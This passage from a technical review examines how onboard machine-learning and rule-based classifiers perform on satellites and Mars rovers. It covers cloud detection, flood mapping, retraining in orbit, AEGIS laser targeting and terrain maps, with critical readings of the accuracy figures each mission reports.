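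Two images are weak evidence of the classifier's average accuracy, since IPEX had already processed more than 450. Still, training on only four balloon pictures made the classifier usable in good conditions, probably because cloud, ground and black space look so different. The team planned to consider retraining it on a wide range of images from orbit.

### Φ-Sat-1 and OPS-SAT

Φ-Sat-1 launched on September 3, 2020 with CloudScout, a CNN that detects clouds (*TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities*, 2026). *Lightweight Cloud Masking Models for On-Board Inference in Hyperspectral Imaging* (Ali, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) calls the satellite the first demonstration of onboard AI, but that overlooks the earlier EO-1 and IPEX missions. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) says the first neural network in space flew on DEMETER, a French satellite launched in 2004, and processed signals rather than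 images.

CloudScout's developers had no images from the satellite's own camera before launch, so they trained the network on Sentinel-2 images altered to look more like that camera's. Ali and colleagues report that it was 92 per cent accurate in ground tests. This figure counts both kinds of mistake equally, although deleting a clear image is worse than sending a cloudy one. *Selected Trends in Artificial Intelligence for Space Applications* (2022) describes the flight as a demonstration that a satellite could discard cloudy images, which is a weaker claim than saying it discarded the right ones.

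ESA launched the OPS-SAT satellite in 2019 to test software in orbit. In one experiment, it held a public competition to train an image classifier for the satellite. All competitors received the same network design, which ESA had already tested for use on board, and the organisers chose the best of the trained versions to run in orbit. Another program, *OPS-SAT SmartCam*, let outsiders supply whole classifiers and link them in a chain, with each one's output deciding which ran next. Chaining makes it easy to add a specialised class, but if the first classifier mislabels an image, the image goes to the wrong classifier next. The same can happen between the two stages of MSLNet.

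An update is much safer if it changes only the network's weights and leaves the software unchanged, because engineers don't have to retest all the code. A flood-mapping experiment soon relied on this approach.

### A flood detector that failed on its own camera

In June 2021 the Italian company D-Orbit launched a satellite carrying WorldFloods, a set of networks that label each pixel as land, water or cloud. *In-orbit demonstration of a re-trainable machine learning payload for processing optical imagery* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2023) describes the flight. The team had trained the networks on Sentinel-2 images, but the satellite's camera was little better than a webcam.

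| | Sentinel-2 | The satellite's camera |
|---|---|---|
| Width of ground per pixel | 10 m (after resampling) | About 1 km |
| Colour bands | 13, including infrared | 3 (red, green, blue) |
| Brightness levels | 4,096 | 256 |
| Calibrated | Yes | No |

The team expected problems and prepared a version that used only the three visible bands, but it produced mostly random noise on an image from the satellite's camera. Matching the colours of the two cameras did not help, and neither did training on Sentinel-2 images blurred to the coarser resolution.

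The satellite then sent down four full images. People outlined land, water and cloud in each, and the team cut the images into 5,048 overlapping squares for training. The team trained networks on three images and tested them on the fourth, repeating this until each image had served as the test image once. The new networks matched the hand-drawn outlines about as well as, or better than, the old ones had on Sentinel-2 images. Networks trained from scratch did as well as fine-tuned ones, so the earlier training seems to have contributed very little.

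The satellite could receive packets of no more than 500 KB, so the team chose a small CNN with 260,000 parameters, about 540 KB before compression. The alternatives were 16 to 28 times larger. After the upload, the satellite produced a good water map of an image left out of training, although the map wrongly showed some water in a corner that the lens had darkened.

The repair is convincing, but four images cannot show how well the network would perform in other seasons or regions. The camera would also miss many floods at 1 kilometre per pixel.

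During the flight, the team also tested the flood detector on a Sentinel-2 image loaded before launch. The satellite's water map matched one from a duplicate computer on the ground across more than 99.99 per cent of the image. *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) reports a similar result from the International Space Station, where a large general-purpose network gave almost the same outputs as on the ground. A power fault had disabled the camera there, so the team could use only images sent up from Earth. Such tests show that the computer works in orbit, but not that the classifier works on images from the spacecraft's own camera. The flood detector passed its test but still failed on its own camera's images.

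### Retraining without sending the pictures home

Retraining a classifier on the ground requires sending images down and a new network up, which takes more radio time than some satellites have. Training on board avoids this, but the satellite still needs correct labels. *Fast model inference and training on-board of Satellites* (2023) suggests three ways to get them: carry samples of known material, photograph a place whose condition is known, or receive labels from a satellite with better instruments.

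SpIRIT, an Australian satellite about the size of a shoebox, used weather records. It could send about 1 MB a day and receive about 100 KB, shared with its other instruments. A full image took up 6 or 7 MB. Its cloud detector had about 2.5 million adjustable numbers, so replacing them all would have taken some 50 days even at two bytes each. Joukhadar, Ortiz del Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On-Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT Nanosatellite*, describe how they retrained the detector while nearly all of its images stayed in orbit:

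1. The satellite classified 128 of its own images and sent down only the scores, times and positions.
2. For each image, the team looked up the cloud cover at 36 points around that position in a reconstruction of past weather. If the average was above 20 per cent, the label was "cloudy".
3. If the 36 values varied too much, the satellite sent a thumbnail of about 500 KB and a person chose the label.
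4. The team picked the ten images where the network's calibrated confidence differed most from the weather data, and sent up only their labels.
5. The satellite retrained the last layer of the network on those ten images.

The team had trained the original network on 76,800 squares from Sentinel-2 images. The improvement reported after retraining implies that the original was no better than guessing on SpIRIT's images. The F1 score rose by 0.871, and since F1 cannot exceed 1, it must have started at 0.129 or lower. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a cloudy image scores higher than a clear one, rose by 0.510, so it started at 0.49 at best, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

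It is unclear how good the new network is. The team planned to test it on the other 118 images, but the spacecraft began to fail after the first 20. Seventeen of those were cloudy, so a program that always answered "cloudy" would have an F1 score of 0.92. The second measure depends on how the network ranked only three clear images. The weather records also supplied 16 of the 20 test labels, so the test partly measures whether the network had learned to agree with those records. Choosing the images with the greatest disagreement finds the network's mistakes efficiently, but it also favours cases where the weather record is wrong.

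Persistence, a Canadian mission planned for 2025, was due to provide a fairer comparison. *Advancing AI Reliability for Space Missions through Machine Learning Operations* (Bonham-Carter, Pascual and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to retrain some networks regularly for a year and leave others as they were at launch. Before an upload, a new network would have to reach 70 per cent accuracy on labelled images and run on a copy of the satellite's computer. The ground team would also test it on pictures from another satellite with the same type of camera. To save radio time, they would send only the parts of the network that had changed. No results seem to have appeared yet.

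### Steering a camera away from cloud

The CubeSat CogniSAT-6 runs a cloud detector before taking its main picture, to avoid taking a cloudy one. JPL and two companies, Ubotica and Open Cosmos, tested this in orbit from July to September 2025. *Dynamic Targeting on CogniSAT-6* (Chien, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests.

The satellite first tilts 50 degrees forward and photographs the ground that it will pass over 90 seconds later. While it swings back, a CNN marks the clouds. The program averages the result along the direction of flight, which leaves one cloud value *c*ₓ for each position *x* across the track. The camera's next picture will cover *m* of these positions, so the program finds the starting position *j* with the lowest total:

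$$j^{*}=\arg\min_j\sum_{x=j}^{j+m-1}c_x$$

It then looks up the sideways tilt for that strip in a table prepared on the ground, and the satellite takes the picture.

Only the comparison between strips matters, so overestimating cloud equally everywhere does no harm. But if the CNN misclassified a bright salt flat as cloud, the satellite would turn away from clear ground.

The steep forward view caused two problems. The camera reads its colour bands one after another, and at 50 degrees the bands no longer lined up, so a classifier that relied on several of them received misaligned colours. The team switched to a classifier that uses a single black-and-white band and began testing a way to correct the alignment. The Earth's rotation also moves the ground by as much as 42 kilometres at the equator during the 90 seconds, so the tilt has to allow for that.

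By the end of August 2025, the team had made eight test flights. The flight report shows that the sequence works, but gives no figure for how often the camera saw clearer ground than it would have by pointing straight down. Japan's GOSAT-2 satellite already uses a separate forward-looking camera to avoid cloud in routine operation, though Chien and colleagues do not say whether its cloud detector is learned.

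JPL has planned tests in which one satellite's detections would direct another that follows it, so a false alarm would waste observations by both. *Learning in Orbit*, published in October 2026, describes a spacecraft that trained a network for thermal images on board and used it to control its own pointing.

ESA's Φ-Sat-2, launched in 2024, carries an AI computer and a camera with several colour bands for uses such as detecting wildfires, according to IoT World Today's *AI-Powered Satellite to Enhance Real-Time Earth Monitoring*. No accuracy figures from orbit seem to have been published.

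### Errors in images that nobody receives

When a satellite deletes images it classifies as cloudy, it also deletes the evidence of its mistakes. Suppose it takes 1,000 pictures, of which 600 are cloudy and 400 clear. It deletes 560 of the cloudy ones and, by mistake, 40 of the clear ones. Its operators receive 400 pictures and can see that 40 are cloudy, so they know exactly how many cloudy pictures the classifier missed. But they can't tell from those pictures that 40 clear ones were lost. If the satellite had deleted 200 clear pictures, fewer would have arrived, and the operators might have attributed the drop to cloudier weather.

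They can find out by asking for a random sample of the rejected images. If a share *q* of the rejects are clear, the chance that a sample of *n* contains none of them is about

$$(1-q)^n$$

Here *q* is 40 out of 600. A sample of 30 would miss the problem completely about 13 per cent of the time, and a sample of 100 would miss it about one time in a thousand. But 100 extra pictures is a lot to transmit for a satellite that is deleting images to save radio time.

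HYPSO-1, a Norwegian satellite that looks for harmful algae, can send only five or six images a day but could take many more. In 2024, its operators considered letting an onboard classifier decide which images to send. The classifier, a support vector machine (SVM), sorts pixels into 11 classes, including "strange water", which may contain algae or sediment. The operators first ran it for a few months while still sending images as usual, and compared its classifications with the images (Berg, Langer and colleagues, 2024, *Onboard classification to guide capture downlink using the HYPSO-1 satellite*).

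In an image of Lake Erie, the SVM labelled what was probably dark forest as strange water, so the satellite would have given that image priority for the wrong reason. In an image of the Caspian coast, it labelled overexposed sand as thick cloud. The team concluded that the SVM was too inaccurate to rely on and needed retraining. No images were lost in finding this out, because the team was still receiving them.

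Berg and colleagues also argue against deleting rejected images, even with a better classifier, because a strange result may come from a fault in the satellite. If the camera pointed at the wrong place, many images in a row would lack the expected target, and deleting them would remove evidence of the fault. They propose sending the rejected images whenever the radio is free, and sending a map of the classes for every image.

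Other missions have found cheaper ways to check, each with a weakness.

| What the satellite sends | Where | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| A small selection of full images | IPEX | Uncommon errors |
| Small crops from each image | IPEX | Errors outside the crops |
| A map of the classes | IPEX; proposed for every HYPSO-1 image | Errors that look plausible on a map |
| Cloudy areas in reduced quality | Planned for several missions, including Φ-Sat-2 | Fine detail under "cloud" that was really clear ground |
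| Scores, times and positions | SpIRIT | Errors that the weather records share |

TextureCam took each crop from the middle of an area that it had assigned to a single class, as far as possible from the edges. The classifier was probably right most often there, so the crops were a good summary of the image but a poor test of the classifier. IPEX also sent the five spots that stood out most from their surroundings, chosen by a program that did not use the classes. This gives people a better chance of noticing the classifier's mistakes, but measuring how often they happen would require choosing crops at random.

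### What would change at another planet

Any new planetary mission would probably face the same mismatch between the training images and those from its own camera. Three of the networks described here were trained on Sentinel-2 images because their own cameras had not yet taken pictures from orbit, and two of those proved useless at first. A network for a new probe to one of Jupiter's moons would have even fewer suitable training images. The mission would need time to send back unselected images early on, and a way to receive a new network afterwards.

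Training a classifier is easier for an orbiter that has been at Mars for years, because its archive already holds plenty of images from the right camera. Engineers would still have to train on images in the form available on board. The expert who wrote EO-1's classifier by hand did this by processing the training images on the ground only as far as the satellite could.

A classifier's results would be much harder to check independently at another planet than in Earth orbit. SpIRIT's team could look up the weather, and a map shows that a forest beside Lake Erie is not water. EO-1 could photograph the same place up to five times in 16 days, and other satellites could photograph it too. At Mars, a second camera may be able to check a few sites, as HiRISE did for the fresh craters, but farther out there may be no other spacecraft.

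Cloud is also an unusually easy target because it is so common. According to Berg and colleagues, it covers more than 54 per cent of the Earth's land and 68 per cent of its oceans, so even a mediocre detector is right most of the time when it reports cloud. By contrast, fresh impacts on Mars are so rare that most of the crater classifier's detections were false alarms. A good record with clouds is therefore weak evidence that an onboard classifier could be trusted to find something rare.

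## Rovers that choose their own laser targets

AEGIS, the software that picks rocks for Mars rovers to study, uses rules written by engineers and settings adjusted by scientists, and is not a learned classifier. But it has been in use on Mars rovers longer than any other system for choosing science targets, and it offers the best evidence of how a planetary mission team works with software that chooses what an instrument measures. It began aiming a colour camera on Opportunity in 2010, and has aimed Curiosity's laser since 2016 and Perseverance's since 2022.

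All three versions find their targets with Rockster, the hand-designed outline detector. *AEGIS Automated Targeting for the MER Opportunity Rover*, by Estlin, Bornstein and colleagues, describes its use on Opportunity. *Automating Science on Mars* (Francis and Estlin, 2018) names it as Curiosity's method too and does not mention TextureCam, the learned alternative that JPL had considered. In 2024 Francis and colleagues reported that Perseverance was still using Rockster. News reports often fail to distinguish between hand-designed and learned methods. Curiosity's team chose settings that favoured bedrock, but *With a Better Brain, Curiosity Mars Rover Picks Its Own Targets* (Emspak, 2017) says the team "trained" the rover to study it. The closest thing to training came before the upload to Opportunity, when engineers tuned the software on 246 pictures from Spirit and Opportunity, including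 many kinds of terrain so that the settings would not suit only one.

### From picture to laser pulse

Curiosity's laser instrument, ChemCam, can measure rocks up to 7 metres away. Each pulse turns a spot about half a millimetre wide into glowing gas, and the colours of the light show which chemical elements the rock contains. Perseverance's SuperCam works the same way and also takes other measurements, including infrared. Because the spot is so small, a person or software has to aim the laser.

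A run on either rover goes as follows:

1. After a drive, the rover photographs the ground with its navigation cameras, in a direction that operators chose in advance. The cameras work as a stereo pair, so the software can calculate distances.
2. Rockster marks the lines where brightness changes sharply. Some of these lines follow the horizon or the texture within a rock, so the program cuts them at sharp bends and joins pieces whose ends lie close together. It then fills in the background from outside, and each enclosed area that remains is a candidate.
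3. The software measures each candidate's brightness, size, shape and position. One measure of shape is the square of the perimeter divided by the area, which is higher for ragged outlines.
4. Filters remove candidates that are too small, out of the laser's range, or too close to the rover's hardware or the direction of the sun.
5. The software ranks the remaining candidates by a formula that the scientists have set, called the target signature.
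6. The instrument turns to the top candidate, or the top few, and fires at a short row or grid of points. On Perseverance this typically takes 300 pulses per target.

The target signature is a weighted sum. If a candidate has the measured properties *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, its score is

$$f=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i\,\alpha_i\,x_i,\qquad \alpha_i\in\{-1,1\},\quad \beta_i\in[0,1]$$

Each *α* sets whether the scientists prefer a high or a low value of that property, and each *β* sets how much the property matters. Suppose they want large, bright rocks, and measure both properties on a scale from 0 to 1. Rock A has a size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.3, and rock B has a size of 0.5 and a brightness of 0.8. With a weight of 1 for size and 0.5 for brightness, A scores 1.05 and B scores 0.90, so A ranks higher. If the scientists raise the weight for brightness to 1, B ranks higher, with 1.3 to A's 1.2.

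The formula ranks shapes in a picture without identifying them, so a bright patch of soil with a closed outline can outscore a dark rock. Opportunity's cruder version could combine only two properties, because the command that started it had room for few settings. It also had no stereo distances, so it could not calculate a rock's true size.

A full run on Curiosity or Perseverance takes 2.5 to 7.5 minutes, according to JPL, and longer when there are many candidate targets. Much of that time is due to the rovers' slow processors. In 2014, an ordinary desktop computer could process a typical picture in less than a second.

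The filters in step 4 duplicate some of the rover's own protections to avoid losing observations. If AEGIS picked a rock in line with the rover's arm, for example, the flight software would refuse to fire the laser. AEGIS therefore checks the actual position of the arm and suspension before it picks a target. On Perseverance, which can store a target and measure it later, AEGIS also discards the target if the arm or wheels have moved since it was picked. By May 2026, no AEGIS command on Perseverance had triggered the rover's own protections.

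### Correcting the aim at small veins

AEGIS has a second mode for targets that people have already chosen. Some of the most interesting features in Curiosity's crater are veins of calcium sulphate left by water, and many are less than 5 millimetres wide. The rover's mast typically has a pointing uncertainty of about 2 milliradians, or 6 millimetres at a distance of 3 metres, so an entire row of laser points can miss a vein.

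In this mode the rover first takes a close-up with ChemCam's telescopic camera. Rockster outlines the features in the close-up, the software ranks them by the scientists' criteria (usually favoring bright veins), and the rover re-aims the laser at the top one. Francis, Estlin and colleagues report in *AEGIS Intelligent Targeting Deployed for the Curiosity Rover's ChemCam Instrument* that this adds 90 to 100 seconds to an observation. If the laser misses, the team can lose a whole sol, or lose the chance to measure the vein if the rover is about to drive away.

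The team used this "pointing insurance" only twice in the first year, according to JPL's *Laser-targeting A.I. Yields More Mars Science* (2017). Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* reports that both times it corrected a shot that would have missed. By March 2018 it had improved the aim in every run, though the original aim would have missed in only some of them. The record is good but short, and the task is easier than choosing a rock because a person has already pointed the camera at something worth measuring. The two modes can also run in sequence, the first choosing a rock and the second finding a vein in it.

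### The first year on Curiosity

JPL installed AEGIS on Curiosity in October 2015 and expanded what it could do in stages, finally allowing it to fire the laser. The science team used it 54 times between May 13, 2016 and April 7, 2017. Over the last 2.5 kilometres of driving in that period, more than 93 per cent of the targets it chose were the material the scientists most wanted, compared with about 24 per cent expected without it.

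The team wanted to measure outcrop, which is bedrock exposed at the surface, and specifically the mudstone of the Murray formation, which may have settled in ancient lakes (Yirka, 2017, *Software on Mars rover allows it to pick research targets autonomously*). Measuring it after every drive would show whether its chemistry changed along the route, and so whether the water had changed.

A choice therefore counted as correct if it was the right kind of material. Popular Science describes the 93 per cent as the share of cases in which AEGIS chose the same target as a human would have, which is a much stronger claim. A scene may contain dozens of pieces of outcrop, and AEGIS's choice could count as correct even if it picked a dull one when a geologist might have preferred one with a vein or an odd colour.

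The 24 per cent is an estimate for "blind" targeting, the team's earlier method, in which the rover fired at a fixed angle after a drive and measured whatever was there. Raymond Francis, who led the engineering of AEGIS on Curiosity, told JPL that it hit soil half the time. Blind targeting is a fair but low baseline for what the rover could otherwise have done in those hours.

The study's abstract also reports that every observation produced a successful geochemical measurement. This shows that the laser was in focus and the instrument worked, but not that the rover chose the right material, since a good measurement of the wrong material would also count as a success. *AI for Science in Space*, a critical review by Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction between completing an action and getting evidence that answers the intended question.

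Over the first four years, to sol 2,830, AEGIS picked the preferred material more than 86 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent expected from blind targeting. This is lower than the first-year rate, but the expected blind rate fell as well, so the preferred material was probably harder to find and the software had not necessarily become worse. The first-year rate is also based on few runs. If it covers about 50 choices, only about three were wrong.

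ChemCam also collected more data, though the published figures differ. Yirka reports an increase from 256 to 327 targets a day, while JPL reports an increase from 255 to 311 laser shots a day. Shots are a far more plausible unit, because a single target can take hundreds. JPL calls the increase 25 per cent, but its figures give 22 per cent. Both sources compare data collection before and after, so other changes in the mission could account for part of the increase.

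### Wrong picks and what the team changed

The fullest list of mistakes comes from Opportunity. Estlin and colleagues list its first 16 runs, over about 14 months, with up to ten top-ranked detections from each. Grouped by scene, the totals are:

| What the picture showed | Runs | Detections that were rock | Detections that were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcrop, boulders or loose rocks | 10 | 96 | 1 |
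| Mainly soil | 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Not reported (run stopped at its time limit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 83 per cent of Rockster's detections were rock, but its accuracy depended on how much rock was in the scene. It was almost always right when there was plenty, but when there was hardly any, it either detected nothing, as happened twice, or detected things that weren't rock. The crater classifier had the same weakness on a far larger scale.

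Each false alarm had a traceable cause. On sol 2,204, a fault ended a drive early and left the rover in an unexpected place, where all ten detections were marks in its own wheel tracks. These were not entirely useless, because scientists sometimes study soil that the wheels have disturbed. On sol 2,325, the top target was a piece of cabling on the rover's deck that stuck out slightly beyond the area the software masks out. On sol 2,428, operators had allowed very small targets, and the software found several false ones, with the top one near the horizon. The team then changed the settings to prevent the last two kinds of error. Operators can also limit the search to part of the picture.

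On Curiosity, Rockster sometimes included a rock's shadow in its outline. The shadow could lower the rock's measured brightness, which is averaged over the whole outline, and shift the laser's aim, which is set to the middle of the outline.

Perseverance's usual settings favour light-toned outcrop, since bedrock there is generally lighter than the loose soil around it. When a scene has only a few small, dark rocks, the software may pick the pale soil between them instead. Francis and colleagues found that this happens in a small minority of cases. They found it more often where rocks are sparse, and apparently also where the soil looks rough, because rough ground gives Rockster more edges to join into outlines.

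The software has also failed to pick a target. At the end of one drive in which Perseverance chose its own path, the rover stopped on a slope with its camera facing west and tilted up, and the sun was in the picture. Rockster found very few candidates, and the filters removed them all because the stereo distances were unreliable. For the rest of that series of drives, operators fixed the problem by pointing the camera away from the west, without changing the software.

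The team could find these errors because the rover sends back pictures of both the scene and the chosen target, which let a geologist see what AEGIS picked and what it passed over. Operators of a satellite that deletes cloudy images can't check the deleted ones in this way. However, the published success rates for AEGIS cover only the targets it chose, so they don't show how often it passed over a better rock.

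### An earlier search for dust devils and clouds

Two older programs on Spirit and Opportunity had more in common with the cloud-sorting satellites. One searched images for clouds and the other for dust devils, the small whirlwinds that lift dust from the surface. *Automatic detection of dust devils and clouds on Mars* (Castano, Fukunaga and Biesiadecki, 2008) describes both. JPL had uploaded them by 2006, and they were the first programs to analyse science images on board the rovers.

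The dust-devil detector, also built without machine learning, compared a series of pictures of the same view and marked areas that changed from one to the next. The rover could then send home only the pictures in which something had moved. A distant dust devil may change a picture barely more than the camera's own noise does, so a detector sensitive enough to find faint ones will also respond to noise.

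The proportion of the dust devil detector's alarms that are false depends heavily on where the rover is. Scientists recorded three seasons of dust devils at Spirit's landing site, but Opportunity captured none for its first several years, according to New Mexico State University's *Dust Devils*. Any alarm raised by a picture without a dust devil is false, so the detector's alarms would probably have been much less reliable on Opportunity than on Spirit.

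A false alarm from the dust-devil detector wastes some radio time, while a miss could go unnoticed if the rover discarded the pictures, as on the cloud-sorting satellites. AEGIS carries less of that risk because it adds measurements instead of removing pictures. On Opportunity, AEGIS ran through the older detector's existing command, so the team didn't have to write a new version of the flight software.

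### How the science teams use it

AEGIS runs mostly in the idle hours after a drive. Scientists choose where the camera points, what kind of rock to prefer and what the laser should do. They can change these settings for every run but often leave them alone for long periods, because one set of preferences works on many kinds of ground. Francis and colleagues say the inputs were designed to add as little work as possible for the operations team.

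In the first year, Curiosity's team ran AEGIS after almost every drive unless the batteries were low or too much data was already waiting to go to Earth. Scientists still chose most of ChemCam's targets, according to JPL's *Autonomous Selection of a Rover's Laser Target on Mars*.

They also began to plan around the extra measurements, as *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into Mars Science Laboratory rover mission operations* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2018) describes. If a site has three kinds of rock and AEGIS has already measured one, the team can spend its own time on the other two. Results sometimes arrive in time for the next sol's planning, and scientists can return to a target with unusual chemistry for a closer look. On sol 1,612, an AEGIS target on Curiosity had the highest chlorine concentration that ChemCam had measured. On Perseverance, a target from sol 910 provided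 the first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hot-water system in Jezero crater. Both results came from measuring more rocks. The software had no information about chemistry, so neither result shows that it recognised an interesting rock.

Perseverance started with a simple version of AEGIS in May 2022. In February 2023 it received a version with adjustable settings, which NASA's *SuperCam Gains New Artificial Intelligence Capabilities with AEGIS Upgrade* calls "AEGIS-Heavy". This version can choose up to five rocks at a time, search in front of the rover as well as to its right, and take infrared measurements of its targets.

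Perseverance has to cover long distances, and driving often takes up time that scientists would otherwise use to measure rocks they had chosen. Between sols 1,092 and 1,175 it drove 2.44 kilometres, and the team included AEGIS in 45 of its 48 plans. People chose half of the 112 targets that SuperCam measured with its laser in that period, and AEGIS chose the other half. In 12 of the plans, AEGIS chose every target. Scientists therefore no longer always choose most of the targets, at least when the rover has to cover ground quickly.

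By May 11, 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance. Perseverance's total was 170 in September 2024, so its rate has stayed at about six targets a month since the beginning. Curiosity's rate was about six a month in the first two years and has been just under five since.

### Frequent use and the cost of a bad choice

The scientists use AEGIS so steadily mainly because a bad choice of target does little harm, more than because they trust the software's judgement. Before AEGIS, Curiosity's team was willing to fire the laser blind, with perhaps a one-in-four chance of hitting the material it wanted. A team that accepts those odds would use almost any program that improved on them, so its use of AEGIS is weak evidence that it believes the 93 per cent figure.

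A poor pick wastes some power, radio time and a few minutes that the rover would probably have spent waiting. Even then the team gets a measurement of soil, which it sometimes asks for anyway. When power or radio time is short and a run would compete with something else, the team may leave AEGIS out. *Space AI* (2025) calls this "conservative autonomy", in which software chooses only within limits that people have approved beforehand. The limits also helped such systems get on board. According to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023), early onboard science programs tended to be simple and to do only one thing, partly to overcome perceptions of risk.

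In one case, SuperCam measurements of targets selected by AEGIS showed that the rocks around Perseverance lacked the chemistry the team was seeking, so the team moved the rover on without taking time to collect a sample. A mistake could have meant leaving behind a rock worth bringing back to Earth. But the team had the results before deciding to leave, so it was relying mainly on SuperCam's measurements and its own interpretation of them.

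Scientists were also relying on the chosen rocks to represent the site, so the software's preferences could mislead them. If AEGIS always favours large, light outcrop, they will learn little from its measurements about the darker rocks nearby. The same preference could distort studies that use hundreds of AEGIS targets to trace how the chemistry varies along a route. Francis and colleagues note that the data are directly comparable with those from human-selected targets. This is true of each measurement, since the instrument works in the same way, but the two sets of rocks were sampled differently.

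Comparing AEGIS's choices with those of geologists would give better evidence of its judgement than counting how often it has been used. Wang and colleagues argue that to claim that software makes scientific decisions, one needs an explicit objective, a choice that depends on the evidence acquired, and a meaningful baseline. AEGIS has the first two, but the published success rates compare it only with a laser fired at a fixed angle. Geologists could look at the same navigation pictures, without knowing what the software had picked, and mark the rock they would have measured. The nearly 900 targets from the two rovers would provide plenty of pictures for this comparison.

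## Terrain maps for landing sites and rover drives

A wrong label on a terrain map could lead to the loss of a rover, whereas a wrong choice of rock by AEGIS wastes only a few minutes. The Spirit rover got permanently stuck in sand in 2009. *AI4MARS* (Swan, Atha and colleagues, 2021) reports that Curiosity nearly got stuck in sand at Hidden Valley and that pointed rocks have punctured its aluminium wheels. The rovers' navigation software judges the ground only by its shape, which it works out from stereo images, so it can't tell loose sand from equally flat bedrock. Human drivers recognise sand by looking at the images, and terrain classifiers are meant to do the same over areas too large for people to map.

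### From pixels to slip and driving time

A terrain classifier assigns a class to every pixel, a task called semantic segmentation, whereas the archive classifiers tag a whole picture or patch. The network uses the area around each pixel to score every class, then selects the class with the highest score. It is less reliable near the edge of an image, where part of that area is missing.

Developers score the resulting maps by precision and recall, counted in pixels, and by intersection over union (IoU):

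$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP+FN}$$

For each class, *TP* is the number of pixels correctly assigned to it, *FP* the number wrongly assigned to it and *FN* the number missed. Suppose a scene has 100 pixels of sand ripples, and the classifier labels 100 pixels as ripples, 80 of them correctly. Precision and recall are both 0.80, but the IoU is 80 out of 120, or 0.67.

To plan a drive, engineers need to know what each class does to the wheels. The main measure is slip, the share of the wheels' motion that fails to move the rover as intended. Chiu, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive on Mars*, give the formula for the estimate that Perseverance records as it drives:

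$$S=\frac{\lVert p_{wo}-p_{vo}\rVert}{d_{wo}}$$

Here *p*<sub>wo</sub> is the rover's position calculated from its wheel rotation, *p*<sub>vo</sub> is its position calculated from its camera images, and *d*<sub>wo</sub> is the distance the wheels would have covered without slipping. If the wheels turn far enough to cover 10 metres but the images show that the rover moved 7, the slip is 0.3.

Engineers can then estimate how long a route will take. If stretch *i* is *d*ᵢ metres long, the speed there without slip is *v*ᵢ and the expected slip is *S*ᵢ, a simple estimate is

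$$T=\sum_i\frac{d_i}{v_i\,(1-S_i)}$$

On a hypothetical route with 100 metres of bedrock and 100 metres of ripples, a rover with a speed of 100 metres an hour and a slip of 0.3 on the ripples only would take about 2.4 hours. If the classifier mistakes the ripples for bedrock, the estimate drops to 2 hours. The 26-minute delay hardly matters, but the route planner may also send the rover across ripples it would otherwise have avoided.

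Resolution also limits maps made from orbit. Rover drivers worry about rocks taller than about 30 centimetres. Such a rock might be half a metre wide, or two pixels in a HiRISE image. Orbital maps can show how densely rocks cover an area, but the rover's own cameras have to find most individual rocks.

### SPOC and NASA's rovers

JPL's terrain classifier is SPOC (Soil Property and Object Classification), which Rothrock, Ono and colleagues published in 2016. It has versions for orbital images and for rover images.

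JPL used the orbital version of SPOC to help assess landing sites for Mars 2020, which put Perseverance in Jezero crater. Engineers compared the candidate sites by how often the rover would meet hazards. Curiosity had driven mostly where rocks covered 7 per cent of the ground or less, and the engineers concluded that Perseverance would have to drive itself through denser hazards than Curiosity could handle. The assessment affected the design of the rover as well as the choice of site. But the assessment also drew on rock density and models of the whole mission, so it is unclear how much SPOC's classes contributed.

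Planners used similar maps to look for places where a later spacecraft could land to collect Perseverance's samples. *Identifying Candidate Landing and Sample Tube Depot Sites and Characterizing Rover Traverses* reports about 250 candidate landing sites within 500 metres of the rover's expected paths. Rocks covered about 5 per cent of the ground along most of those paths and up to 15 per cent in patches. Planners intended to postpone the final choice until, among other things, they could compare the orbital images with the rover's own.

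SPOC's developers wanted to predict where Curiosity's wheels would slip. Terrain type alone can't predict this, because a rover slips more on a steep slope than on a gentle slope of the same sand. Cunningham, one of the developers, proposed combining the terrain class with the slope, according to Chiu and colleagues. A JPL poster describes a different approach, in which a CNN estimates the soil's physical properties from images and a wheel-soil model uses them to calculate slip and driving energy. JPL compared the predicted energy with measurements from a test rover, but this test was on Earth.

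Swan and colleagues wrote in 2021 that SPOC had become part of the software for Curiosity's ground operations, a use that another JPL poster also lists. But they also wrote that people still planned the vast majority of drives by assessing the terrain themselves. No published account seems to describe a drive that planners changed because of a SPOC label.

SPOC does not steer either rover. In Datanami's *For NASA, AI Is Key to Navigating the Cosmos* (2021), JPL researcher Daftry describes a six-class version designed to run on board, but in September 2026 Perseverance was still planning its paths without it.

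Perseverance has driven more than 45 kilometres, much of it over ground that engineers had mapped from orbit before the landing. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of those maps with the slip and driving times that the rover recorded.

### NOAH-H and the ExoMars landing site

The European Space Agency's equivalent is NOAH-H (Novelty or Anomaly Hunter – HiRISE), a CNN made for its ExoMars rover, Rosalind Franklin. *NOAH-H, a deep-learning, terrain classification system for HiRISE* (Barrett, Balme and colleagues, 2020) presents results for the last two candidate landing sites, Mawrth Vallis and Oxia Planum, the latter of which the agency chose. In slides, team member Wright lists forecasting safe routes and locating hazards among the maps' purposes.

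People trained the network by hand-labelling pixels in 1,504 squares cut from HiRISE images. Each square was 128 metres wide, and together they covered about 25 square kilometres. The 14 classes describe the texture of the ground, such as fractured bedrock or large continuous ripples. Choosing and refining the classes took six months in 2018, but the trained network classifies the terrain in a HiRISE image in about 15 minutes.

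The team also combined the classes into broader groups that match how a geologist would interpret the landscape. NOAH-H has higher precision and recall for these groups than for the individual classes. Many of its errors occur where one texture grades into another, for example between rugged, textured and fractured bedrock, and those errors disappear when all three count as bedrock.

NOAH-H found rectilinear ripples, which form a pattern of cells, with very high precision and recall, even though they were extremely scarce in the training images. Nearly all the examples looked alike, so the high score may not hold in places where the ripples look different. HiRISENet missed almost all "spiders", which were also rare but varied a great deal.

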